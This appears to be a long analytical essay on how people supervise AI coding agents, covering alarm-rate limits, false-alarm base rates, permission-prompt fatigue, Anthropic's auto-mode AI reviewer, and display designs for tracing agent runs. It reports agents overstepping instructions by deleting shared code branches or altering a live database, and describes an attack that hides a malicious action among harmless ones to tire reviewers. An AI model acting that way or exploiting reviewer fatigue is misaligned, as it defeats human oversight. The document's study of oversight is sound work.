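Industry later set numerical limits. According to ABB, an engineering company, the guideline EEMUA 191 first appeared in 1999 and the American standard ISA-18.2 in 2009. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) combines their main targets:

| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Average rate in steady operation | About one alarm per operator every 10 minutes |
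| Highest rate after something goes wrong | No more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes |
| Time spent above that rate, called an alarm flood | Less than 1% |
| Mix of priorities | About 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high |

The average rate is based on an operator needing about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the reading recover. The alarm rate at Three Mile Island was at least ten times the threshold for a flood. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* cites a longer flood at an Esso plant, where investigators counted 8,500 alarms in one 12-hour shift, or about 12 a minute.

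A plant could meet these targets by switching off alarms at random, so the number of alarms can't be the only criterion. HSE, the British safety regulator, adds in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm should be useful to the operator and have a defined response. An agent's message that it has started the tests would not meet this standard, because the supervisor doesn't need to respond, so it belongs in a log.

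The limits are meant for large process plants, and the IChemE Safety Centre advises other industries to adjust them, so they give only a rough comparison. In the earlier fan-out example, one programmer supervised seven agents that each needed attention every 35 minutes. The programmer therefore got a request every five minutes on average, twice the target rate for a control room on a quiet day.

### Why most warnings about rare events are false

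A detector can reduce the number of requests by giving each action a risk score and flagging only those above a threshold. In signal detection theory, flagging a harmful action is a hit and flagging a harmless one is a false alarm. Lowering the threshold produces more hits but also more false alarms.

What a flag is worth also depends on the base rate, the share of all actions that are harmful. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 1% are harmful, and the detector catches 90% of the harmful ones and flags 5% of the rest:

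| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| All actions | 58.5 | 941.5 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of about 58 flags are true alarms, so roughly 15% deserve the supervisor's attention. The detector sounds accurate, but there are 99 times as many harmless actions as harmful ones, and a small percentage of a large number is still a lot of flags. As a formula:

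share of flags that are true = (hit rate × base rate) / (hit rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

Catching all ten harmful actions would raise the share of alarms that are true to only 17%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 48%.

The flags become less informative as agents take fewer harmful actions. If only one of 1,000 actions is harmful, the same detector still raises about 51 flags, and fewer than 2% of them are correct. The supervisor does almost as much checking as before but finds only a tenth as many harmful actions.

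A true-alarm rate of 15% can be acceptable. If each check takes a minute and a harmful action would set the work back a day, checking seven flags to find one real problem is worthwhile. But this holds only if the supervisor examines the fiftieth flag as carefully as the first.

### What people do after many harmless prompts

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work with an agent that asked permission for its actions. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the test was about prompts.

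Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This is consistent with harmless prompts wearing down people's willingness to look, but it doesn't prove that they do. Anthropic reports no comparison group that saw fewer prompts, or a larger share of dangerous ones, so general tiredness could also explain the fall. The testers were also working in a test environment, where a mistake would not have destroyed their own files. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, since about 83% of the dangerous commands got through even early on, perhaps because many of the testers never started reading the prompts.

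Data from real users are harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that they approve 97% of permission prompts, but even a perfectly careful person would approve 99% if 99% of the requests were harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which is more informative. Part of the difference must be that a plan gives people more to disagree with than a single command does, but the rejections at least show that people will object when they have something they can judge.

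Many permission prompts don't tell supervisors what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents that damaged users' files, gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. The study counts 290 reports of damage and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not explain what the command would do to the files. A few cases involved both.

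Approval fatigue can also mislead software that learns from its users. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure. If a system treats those clicks as evidence of trust, it will grant the agent wider permissions because the supervisor was tired. Chemical plants handle a similar problem by letting operators silence a nuisance alarm for a limited time. Coding agents can offer to remember a permission for a session or longer.

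### Auto mode

Claude Code used to ask by default before running a command or changing a file. Users who tired of this could confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, or switch off the permission checks. Sandboxing cut the number of prompts by 84%, according to Anthropic figures quoted in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that sandboxes take work to set up and block some useful tasks, while switching off the checks leaves no protection. Anthropic has recorded incidents in which agents deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, and one in which an agent tried to alter the structure of a live database.

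Auto mode hands most of these approvals to an AI reviewer. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review, since the user can inspect and reverse the edits later. For riskier actions, a fast first stage flags any that look suspicious, and a slower second stage reasons about those. The reviewer gets the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve them. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system escalates to the user.

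The two stages show how much difference a threshold makes. Anthropic tested them on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

In the example of 1,000 actions, ten of them harmful, the first stage alone would raise about 94 flags, 10% of them correct. Both stages together would raise about 12 flags, 68% of them correct, but would miss nearly two of the ten harmful actions instead of fewer than one.

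In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. The 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could easily be several points higher or lower. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a significantly higher miss rate, partly because auto mode doesn't check some file edits.

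Auto mode caught more dangerous commands than people did in the experiment with paid testers. It blocked 89% of them, including 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only six that it had allowed. Requiring both to approve would therefore have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943 out of 1,053, but it would have meant asking a person about every command.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because people chose their own mode, and users of the two modes may have been working on different things.

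On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers, and in October it announced that most of its other apps would follow. The company acknowledges that the change is arguably a step backwards for someone who examines every action, and it still recommends manual review of high-stakes changes to live systems. But few people seem to examine every action. Before the change, a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

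Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. This saves the supervisor many clicks, but it also removes chances to notice what the agent is doing. A reviewer that blocks dangerous actions does not keep an agent on the task either. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than anyone had asked.

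### How experienced users supervise

People change how they supervise agents as they get used to them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, before auto mode became the default, analysed how users of Claude Code approved and interrupted its work:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent's actions needed no approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
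| Turns in which the user interrupted the agent | 5% | About 9% |

For approvals, newer users had fewer than 50 sessions and experienced users had about 750. The newer users in the second row had around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

Anthropic interprets the two increases together as a change in users' strategy. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic concludes that oversight requires being able to intervene when it matters, not approving every action.

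That is plausible, but the interruptions don't show that users catch the mistakes that matter. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users interrupted because they already had what they needed. Experienced users also let the agent work uninterrupted in more than nine turns out of ten, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes from the same data that they don't intervene much more often than less experienced users.

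The comparison may also reflect which users stay long enough to become experienced. The study covered people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions. Following the same users over time would show how much of the difference comes from people changing their habits and how much from some users leaving.

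The agent interrupts its own work too. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request, and only 11% were to get approval for an action. Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments, since the study counted questions but did not measure whether they were worth asking.

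### When a question is worth asking

In the late 1990s the computer scientist Eric Horvitz worked out a rule for deciding this. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a person's email and estimated the probability that they wanted to put a meeting in their calendar. It could then do nothing, ask, or open the calendar and fill in the details. For each option, LookOut calculated an expected value. For acting, this is:

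expected value of acting = p × value if the person wants it + (1 − p) × value if they don't

LookOut chose whether to add a meeting, do nothing, or ask the person by picking the option with the highest expected value. Suppose a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. If p is the probability that the person wants the meeting added, adding it is worth p and doing nothing is worth 1 − p. Suppose also that asking always leads to the right decision but uses attention worth 0.2, so asking is worth 0.8. LookOut should then do nothing if p is below 20%, add the meeting if p is above 80%, and ask in between.

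If the person is concentrating on something else and interrupting them lowers utility by 0.4, the range in which LookOut should ask shrinks to between 40% and 60%. If the loss exceeds 0.5, LookOut should never ask. A program should interrupt when the expected benefit of asking exceeds the loss from interrupting.

For an agent that has already chosen an action and could go ahead without asking, the benefit can be estimated as:

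benefit of asking = chance of a mistake × chance that the supervisor catches it × damage avoided

The middle term is an addition to Horvitz's rule, and the experiment with 1,053 testers makes it hard to justify leaving it out. The table applies the formula to three requests an agent might make while working on the online shop. The figures are invented, and each interruption takes five minutes, including the time the programmer needs to get back to their work.

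| Request | Chance of a mistake | Chance of catching it | Damage | Benefit of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reword a button on the test site | 5% | 80% | 10 minutes | 0.4 minutes |
| Find out what "clear out the old orders" means | 40% | 100% | 3 hours | 72 minutes |
| Delete a customer database that looks unused | 0.5% | 80% | 2,000 hours | 8 hours |

The agent should reword the button without asking, since the programmer can change it back. It should ask whether the programmer wants to delete the old orders, archive them or just hide them from view. The programmer knows the answer and can give it quickly and reliably. The agent should ask early, because the damage from a wrong guess would mostly be work it had to redo. Meanwhile, it can do whatever all three options require, such as listing the orders. Horvitz similarly recommends that a program do less, but do it correctly, when it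 is unsure what someone wants.

The deletion is the least likely of the three to be a mistake, but the one most worth asking about. Even if the programmer were no more attentive than Anthropic's testers and caught only 13.6% of mistakes, asking would be worth about 82 minutes. But 86% of mistaken deletions would go ahead with the programmer's approval. Because a mistake could do this much damage, the agent has to tell the programmer in the prompt which database it will delete, how many customers are in it and whether a backup exists. If the shop could restore a backup within an hour, asking would be worth only about 15 seconds, and the agent could go ahead without asking.

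The rule's weakness is its first term, the chance of a mistake, which somebody has to estimate. LookOut could learn from about 1,000 emails which ones led to meetings, but mistaken database deletions are too rare to learn from in this way. And an agent that has confused the live database with a test copy will report a low chance of error. It is safer for people to decide in advance that the agent must always ask before taking some kinds of action, however confident it is. This need not produce many prompts. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible.

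### The cost to later questions

Horvitz's rule considers one question at a time, but if each question makes the supervisor less attentive to the next, the time it takes understates its burden. Turan (2026) simulated this effect in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. An automatic guard scored 125 actions by coding agents, mostly difficult cases, and sent the riskier ones to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer made no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action fell by two percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20%.

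Sending the reviewer more actions made the simulated system less safe. When the guard sent everything, 57% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 42% when it sent only the riskiest 64%. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, so the simulation shows only that the effect is possible. The simulation also assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, which looks optimistic given that testers missed five out of six dangerous commands early in their sessions.

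An attacker could tire the reviewer on purpose. In the same simulation, one malicious action hidden behind 50 harmless ones got through 40% of the time when the guard sent 88% of routine actions for review, but it never got through when the guard sent 26%. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that researchers at Google DeepMind expect such attacks, along with harmless-looking summaries that exploit people's tendency to trust them.

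Delaying some questions can also save the supervisor's attention. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (1999) describes a method that weighs the harm of delaying a message against the disruption of delivering it immediately. If the programmer hasn't specified a shade of blue, an agent can pick one, note the choice and raise it when the programmer next stops work. But a question about whether to charge customers at midnight has to be asked before then.

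None of this works if every request looks equally urgent, because the programmer then has to open each one to find out whether it concerns a shade of blue or a customer database. *Fortune*'s headline about Anthropic's workforce described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". Industrial plants deal with this problem by reserving the highest priority for about 5% of alarms. Agents could label their requests in the same way, but each agent has information mainly about its own task, and the most important problem in that task may be trivial to the shop. The labels would therefore have to follow a shared scale, such as how much money or data the shop could lose and how soon.

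## Displays that make a large process understandable

A priority label can show the programmer which agent to attend to first, but they still have to find out what has happened in that run. Most agents present their work as a chat or log, with events in the order they occurred. This works well for one agent doing one thing at a time, but in a branching run it separates related events.

Suppose one subagent tries to stop the double charge by locking the order, while another attaches a unique number to each payment. Their messages alternate in the log, and a test result may appear 40 messages after the edit it concerns. To compare the two repairs, the programmer has to pick out the messages about each one and remember them. If the agents later give up on the lock, the messages about it stay in the log and look the same as those about the repair the shop now uses.

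Epperson, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, interviewed five Microsoft developers who had built teams of agents. The developers saved all the agents' messages in one text file and read it after the run. The agents often made a reasonable plan and carried out the first few steps, then got stuck on a step that looked like any other in the log but threw off everything that followed. Two runs in the same study, each an attempt to answer a single question, produced 6,368 and 7,230 words, or about 25 and 29 minutes of reading at 250 words a minute.

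### Showing what must stay true

At Three Mile Island, the control room operators would have had to deduce from two separate readings that the water was boiling. In *Ecological Interface Design*, Vicente and Rasmussen (1992) set out a method for designing displays that show how such readings are related. Operators handle familiar events from experience, and rare but foreseen events by following procedures. They argue that unforeseen events are the main cause of life-threatening accidents, and a designer can't prepare a separate display for each one.

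Their solution is to display the system's constraints, the relationships that hold as long as it works properly. A water tank has a simple one:

water flowing in − water flowing out = change in the water stored

If 10 litres a minute flow in and 6 flow out, the stored water should increase by 4 litres a minute. If it increases by only 1, then 3 litres a minute are going somewhere else, perhaps through a crack, an open drain or a hole nobody anticipated. The operator can detect the fault without a list of possible faults, because a fault breaks at least one constraint like this one. But the display has to include every quantity in the constraint. Without the outflow, the operator couldn't tell whether the constraint held. Since nobody knows in advance which constraint will break, the display needs to cover all those that matter to the plant's goals.

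With three separate dials, the operator has to do the subtraction. An ecological display might draw the expected and actual increases as two bars, so the operator can see a leak as a difference in height. This uses perception, which is faster and easier than reasoning. Vicente and Rasmussen cite an experiment by the psychologist Egon Brunswik in which people judged size either by eye or by arithmetic. More people got exactly the right answer by arithmetic, but the arithmetic answers varied more than ten times as much, because some were wildly wrong. An operator facing something new still has to reason, so Vicente and Rasmussen want the same display to show how the system works.

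In the shop, the number of charges should equal the number of paid orders. If the nightly refund script is hiding double charges, a day with 100 orders might have 108 charges and eight refunds. The daily totals would still match, but a display with one bar for orders and another for charges would show 100 next to 108.

### From the purpose down to the files

To find the constraints, designers can use the abstraction hierarchy, which Rasmussen developed at Risø, a Danish research laboratory. It describes one system several times over, from its purpose down to its physical parts. Vicente and Rasmussen give five levels for industrial plants. The table adapts them to an agent run, with the two-day move of the shop's subscriptions as the example:

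| In a plant | In an agent run | In the shop's move |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Purpose | Every customer pays the right amount once |
| Flows of mass, energy, information or value | Measures of success | Each of the 12,000 subscriptions is active with exactly one company, and its price hasn't changed |
| Basic functions | Functions | Copy subscriptions, convert prices, switch over the collection of payments |
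| Components and their connections | Processes | The agents, scripts and scheduled jobs that carry out these functions |
| Appearance and location of components | Individual actions and files | Each command, the price list, the code of the conversion script |

Links connect each item to those above and below it. A person can go up a level to see why an item is there, or down a level to see how the system does it. Suppose the display shows that 9,000 customers are about to pay more than before. The programmer can go down from that measure to the conversion of prices, then to the script that does it, then to the line that forgets to remove the tax, without opening anything about copying addresses. According to Vicente and Rasmussen, researchers have observed electronics repairers, nuclear plant operators, chess players and expert programmers "zooming in" like this.

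The links are also useful when followed upward. If an agent has left a copy of the customers' details on a test server, the copy would appear at the bottom of the hierarchy with nothing above it, because it serves no function in the finished move. It would be harder to notice in a log, where it would be one copying command among hundreds.

A chart of lead agents and subagents shows which agent assigned work to which, and a folder tree shows where the files are, but neither shows what a piece of work is for. A programmer who notices a wrong price would have to guess which agent or folder to open.

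The measures of success need the most care. "The agents have copied 9,000 subscriptions" describes progress, but it can be true even if every price is wrong. A measure belongs on the second level only if the run can't achieve its purpose without meeting it.

### The simulated water plant

Vicente and Rasmussen tested part of the method on DURESS, a computer simulation of a plant with two water reservoirs. They built one display that showed only the settings of the plant's components and the values the operator was supposed to achieve, and another that also showed the levels in between. According to *what does an ecological interface look like* (2018), the ecological version organised its information around the plant's mass and energy.

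Novices and people with expert knowledge of the theory watched the plant run for 25 to 30 seconds at a time. The plant worked normally in some trials, had a fault in others, and in the rest behaved randomly and broke the laws of physics. After each trial, participants recalled the final values and said what state the plant was in. They had only one session to get used to each display, with no training in diagnosis and no feedback, because the experiment was about how people cope with the unfamiliar.

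People diagnosed the plant's state better with the fuller display, but mainly the experts benefited. Those who diagnosed accurately also tended to remember the higher-level values accurately, while memory for the component settings was not significantly related to diagnosis. People remembered less from the random trials, even though their displays looked the same as in the other trials, much as Chase and Simon's chess master lost his advantage when the pieces were placed at random. The fuller display apparently helped because it matched what the experts already knew about how such a plant works.

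This supports displaying the higher-level values, but it doesn't show that how they are drawn matters. The participants also only watched, whereas in later experiments people ran a simulated process themselves. Those with an ecological display reached their targets faster and kept the process steadier than those with a conventional one.

A better view of a process can also encourage unnecessary intervention. *Ecological Interface Design for Fault Diagnosis of Automated Advice in ATC* summarises a 2017 air traffic control experiment by Borst and colleagues, in which a computer gave advice on keeping aircraft apart, sometimes based on faulty data. When the display linked the aircraft on the radar to the reasons for the advice, people found more faults in heavy traffic. But they also took control from the computer more readily, whether or not anything was wrong. Similarly, a programmer who sees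 more of a run may stop agents that were doing good work.

### When nobody knows the constraints

The main objection to using this method for AI agents is that it requires known constraints. Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledge that designers who don't know a system's constraints can't build its abstraction hierarchy. Physics supplies many of the constraints for a water plant, where mass and energy balance whatever the operator does. But if the shop's owner asks the agents to find out why fewer customers are coming back, no equation relates the evidence to the right answer.

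Besides physical laws, Vicente and Rasmussen also list a system's purposes, legal and company rules, and the limits of its equipment as sources of constraints. *Ecological interface design and computer network management* (Duez and Vicente, 2005) applied the method to computer networks, which people design. Money is a particularly good case because accountants have long required accounts to balance. Even the investigation into lost customers has a few constraints, for example that every figure in the report must come from a sales record and that no agent may email a customer. A display could show whether these constraints hold, but not whether the investigation's explanation is correct.

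This gap matters because people tend to forget what a diagram leaves out. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a diagram that omitted some causes of failure and asked them to estimate how likely various failures were. People largely ignored the missing causes. Telling them to consider what the diagram did not show reduced the error but did not eliminate it. Technical experts made the same mistake. In a study of management decisions, people with a deliberately incomplete diagram did worse than people with no diagram.

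So a display showing that every known constraint holds might make a programmer less likely to look for other problems. The display should at least list what nobody has checked, such as whether the new prices are right for customers abroad. The experiment with the omitted causes suggests that such a list would help but not solve the problem.

Agents can also change the system while the display stays the same. If one of them writes the nightly refund script, the hierarchy needs a new process and the programmer needs to know about it. The agents could update the hierarchy, but the payment company's count of charges would be a safer source for the second level than a number an agent reports.

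### Overview, zoom and links to the source

Displays can also make a large record easier to search without requiring a theory of how the system works. In 1996 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman summed up a common design as "overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand".

AGDebugger, the tool that Epperson and colleagues built after their interviews, has such an overview. It shows each message as a small rectangle in a column, from oldest to newest. The developer can colour the rectangles by sender, recipient or type of message, and click on one to read the message in full. The developer can also return the agents to an earlier message and run them again from there. Each new attempt appears in a new column beside the previous one, rather than below it as in a chat window. Messages that the two attempts share are faint in the new column, so the developer can see where the attempts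 diverge.

An overview is quicker to read than the full log because it leaves out detail. A long block of rectangles in one colour may show that the web-browsing agent did most of the work, but not whether any of it was correct. The supervisor also has to learn what the colours and shapes mean, and how the same event appears in the overview and in the log.

A supervisor who zooms in on one action has to make a series of choices. Suppose a run contains 10,000 actions, and the display sorts them into ten groups, each divided into ten smaller groups, which are each divided into ten more, with ten actions in each of the smallest groups. The supervisor can reach any action in four choices and read 40 lines instead of 10,000. But if they have a 90% chance of choosing correctly each time, they have only a 66% chance of reaching the right action at the first attempt (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). After a wrong choice,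 they have to remember where they have already looked. If an AI model wrote the group headings, a misleading heading can lead them to the wrong group even when they choose sensibly.

Links from claims to sources let a supervisor check a statement without searching the whole trace. *Thoughts at the boundary between machine and mind* (2022), an essay on interfaces for language models, compares this to a file that records where it was downloaded from. But if a report makes 40 claims and each takes two minutes to check, the programmer needs 80 minutes to follow the links. They may also trust a claim because it has a link, as users did with citations in the research that Mitchell and colleagues described. Even a genuine link may lead to a test that proves little, so the programmer still has to read the test.

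### Looking up facts in a finished run

A better display can make a trace much quicker to search. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source program that shows running agents as workers in a cartoon office, each at its own desk. For each agent, the user can open a feed of its reasoning and tool use, a timeline of how it spent its time, the commands it ran, or a technical record of its calls to the model.

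Eight people answered questions about finished runs in which an agent had trained an image classifier or improved the instructions for a model that answers medical questions. Each person used AgentGUI for one run and the agent's standard dashboard for another. The 14 or 15 questions about each run covered what the agent did, how long it took, which files it produced, which commands it ran and what went wrong.

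| | Standard dashboard | AgentGUI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per question | 145 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Questions answered correctly | 80% | 93% |

Participants also reported less mental demand, effort and frustration with AgentGUI. The time saving was statistically significant despite the small group, and was largest for questions about output files, at 74 seconds per question. The difference in accuracy is partly due to one person who answered only 50% correctly with the standard dashboard. Without that score, the dashboard's average would be about 84%.

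Finding facts in a finished trace is weaker evidence of good oversight than steering a live run. In the quiz, the researchers told participants what to look for and where to find it. A programmer watching the subscription move has until midnight to think of asking about tax and decide what to change, while the agents keep adding to the trace. In Endsley's terms, most of the AgentGUI questions tested perception, while a live run also requires comprehension and projection. Zhao and colleagues leave experiments on people steering live runs to future work.

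They did test steering by an AI reviewer, which they call a manager. Small models had to produce 15 files from a made-up patient's medical records. If any were missing, a larger model compared the work with the task, listed what was wrong and told the agent to continue. Each model made 50 runs:

| Size of the agent's model | Completion before the audit | Completion after one audit |
|---|---|---|
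| 0.8 billion parameters | 10% | 26% |
| 2 billion | 54% | 70% |
| 4 billion | 44% | 78% |
| 9 billion | 92% | 98% |

The manager used no more than 1% of the tokens. But the score measured whether the files existed, not whether their contents were right. The manager also had 27 billion parameters, three times as many as the largest agent. The agents got a second attempt, which might have helped even without the manager's comments. Much of the 4-billion-parameter model's gain probably came from correcting one mistake it tended to make, which was saving files to a type of address that its sandbox rejected. The test provides little evidence about frontier models and none about how well a person would steer agents with AgentGUI.

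### Finding an error and correcting it

The AGDebugger experiments came closer to real steering, though they also used runs that had already failed. In the first, six people with computer science backgrounds spent 15 minutes on each of two logs, trying to work out what had gone wrong. They had the full tool for one log and, for the other, a version with no overview and no way to return to an earlier message. They described the errors equally well with both. Even with the full tool, they read for about ten minutes on average before changing anything.

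Five of the six still preferred the full tool, mainly because they could edit a message and watch what the agents did next. Six people are too few to rule out a modest improvement in the descriptions, but their preference doesn't show that there was one. A company that chose a display by asking its supervisors which they liked might not find more errors.

In the second experiment, eight other people received a list of the errors found in the first and had 30 minutes to steer one failed run to the right answer. Only two succeeded. One task was to find the New York Yankees player with the most walks in the 1977 season and report how many times he had batted. The agents had reached the right web page but misread its table. One successful participant told them to sort the table before answering, and the other told them to use code instead of searching the web. Both made these changes near the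 beginning of the run.

Later edits often had no obvious effect, perhaps because many earlier messages still influenced the agents. The same instruction can also produce different results each time, so participants often couldn't tell whether an edit had worked. Epperson and colleagues suggest repeating an edit several times to see whether it works reliably, but this adds columns for the supervisor to compare.

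Some participants failed because they didn't know how the agents worked. They gave the web-browsing agent several jobs in one instruction, although it was designed to take only one. The display could have shown this limit, which is a constraint in Vicente and Rasmussen's sense. The agents dated from 2024, and newer ones would need less help with a baseball statistic, but their supervisors will also be needed mostly for problems the agents can't solve.

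### Three months with an AI learning assistant

Most experiments with displays last an hour or two, too short to show whether people will keep using the displays carefully. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors for three months at their own university in Germany. Alongside their teaching, the tutors reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week.

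After six weeks, the tutors described the work as boring and repetitive, and seven of the eight were unsure whether their comments had any effect. In the ninth week, the researchers introduced six changes:

| Change | What happened |
|---|---|
| A filter for choosing which conversations to review | Tutors valued the control and found the work less monotonous |
| A page for sharing conversations with other tutors | It created a sense of community |
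| Comments on the tutors' own feedback | Welcome, but too infrequent |
| A way to save conversations for later | Little discussed, though one tutor used it to collect cases to talk over with colleagues |
| Messages to students | Some tutors could intervene more directly, but students couldn't reply |
| New instructions for the assistant, based on the tutors' comments | Tutors welcomed the change, but it happened only once |

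The last of these changed the assistant's behaviour rather than the display, and it addressed the tutors' main complaint most directly. Since the researchers did this only once, the tutors remained unsure whether their later comments mattered, and a clearer display can't resolve that doubt if nobody is using the comments. One tutor asked at the end whether anyone would use their reviews to improve the assistant.

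The tutors had the new features for only about three weeks, near the end of term, and no comparison group worked without them. Tutors praised the sharing page, but in the questionnaire all but one rated the work as sociable as before or less so. Faas and colleagues think the page may have made them notice how little contact the work involved. The study examined how the tutors experienced the work, so it doesn't show whether they caught more of the assistant's mistakes.

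The tutors also suggested grouping similar conversations so that they could comment on a whole group at once. They would repeat themselves less, but they might miss a rare mistake in a group of conversations that looked alike.

The tutors also didn't know what the assistant was supposed to do, and no display could have solved that problem. One tutor noticed having criticised something in one conversation and its opposite in another. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can display an agreed standard and show tutors where they disagree, but that someone responsible for the assistant has to set the standard. In an abstraction hierarchy, the assistant's purpose would have been too vague to derive any measures of success from. Until the teaching team decided how much of a solution a hint may give away, a tutor could read every word of a conversation and still not know whether the assistant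 had made a mistake.

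## Changing the goal, stopping and undoing

The tutors in Germany struggled to judge the learning assistant because nobody had decided exactly what it should do. Similarly, people who supervise agents often settle parts of the goal only after the run has started. They then need to steer, which means changing what a process will do next.

A programmer approves when they let an agent publish its repair for the double charge, and reviews when they read the repair to judge whether it is right. Neither has to change the agent's course. The programmer steers when they tell the agent to stop locking orders and give each payment a unique number instead. A refusal can also steer the agent if it comes with a reason. Without one, the agent has to guess what the programmer would accept. GitHub lists feedback on a refused permission request among the ways to steer its coding agent, Copilot.

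### Why people can't state the whole goal at the start

Suppose a programmer gives an agent an instruction that sounds complete: "Make sure no customer pays twice for an order." The agent finds a customer who placed two identical orders four minutes apart, which could be a mistake or presents for twins. It also finds 40 customers who paid twice last month and never complained. The programmer hadn't decided whether to cancel one of the identical orders, or whether to refund the old charges, because they didn't know either case existed.

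A longer planning session may not solve this. In a talk covered in AI Engineer's *Agents need more than a chat* (2026), Jacob Lauritzen, chief technology officer of the legal AI company Legora, gives the example of a report on employment contracts. Nobody can decide how the report should treat an unusual clause until an agent has read the contract containing it. A complete plan may therefore require doing much of the work first.

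People also have to express the goal in a form an agent can work on. Nielsen's *Intentmaking, Sensemaking, and AI Boundary Objects* separates three layers of intent. In the shop, the aspiration is to stop double charges. The operational layer contains the criteria, such as which payments count as duplicates. The instrument layer is what the agent can use directly, for example a test that fails when two charges have the same order number. Someone who types only the aspiration into a chat box leaves the agent to fill in the other two layers.

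### Eleven mathematicians and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is a coding agent that improves programs by a kind of evolution:

1. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluation function, which is code that scores each result.
2. Language models propose changes to the program.
3. AlphaEvolve runs each new version and scores it.
4. Promising versions become starting points for further changes.

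An experiment can last several days and produce tens of thousands of programs, many of them thousands of lines long. Even 20,000 programs of 1,000 lines each would total 20 million lines.

In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues studied how people direct such a process. They spent nine months developing a web interface with experts inside the company. Then 11 mathematicians from universities in the US and Europe used it for three months on their own research problems. The mathematicians created more than 2,300 experiments, an average of about 209 each, and published several papers on their findings.

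Bäuerle and colleagues describe the work as a cycle of two activities. Sensemaking is interpreting the results and working out what went wrong. Intentmaking is discovering, framing and refining the goal by interacting with the system. A mathematician sets up an experiment, sees what AlphaEvolve does with it, realises that the instructions allowed something unwanted or left something out, and starts a revised version.

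Suppose a mathematician wants to know how many equal balls can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. In three dimensions the answer is 12, but in higher dimensions it is very hard to find. The mathematician describes the problem in a chat, and an assistant drafts the starting program, the evaluation function and code to draw the results. The assistant's instructions include advice from experienced users. For this problem, those users had found that AlphaEvolve did better when asked for a time-limited search program that gradually improves an arrangement than when asked for the arrangement itself.

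Before starting the full experiment, the mathematician runs the code in a sandbox and checks the score and the picture. This test takes few resources, while a full experiment can need thousands of calls to language models. An AI reviewer, called a critique agent, also checks the evaluation function for known weaknesses. Many participants deliberately wrote a short first description and then corrected the draft, because they found it easier to see what the assistant had guessed than to specify everything beforehand.

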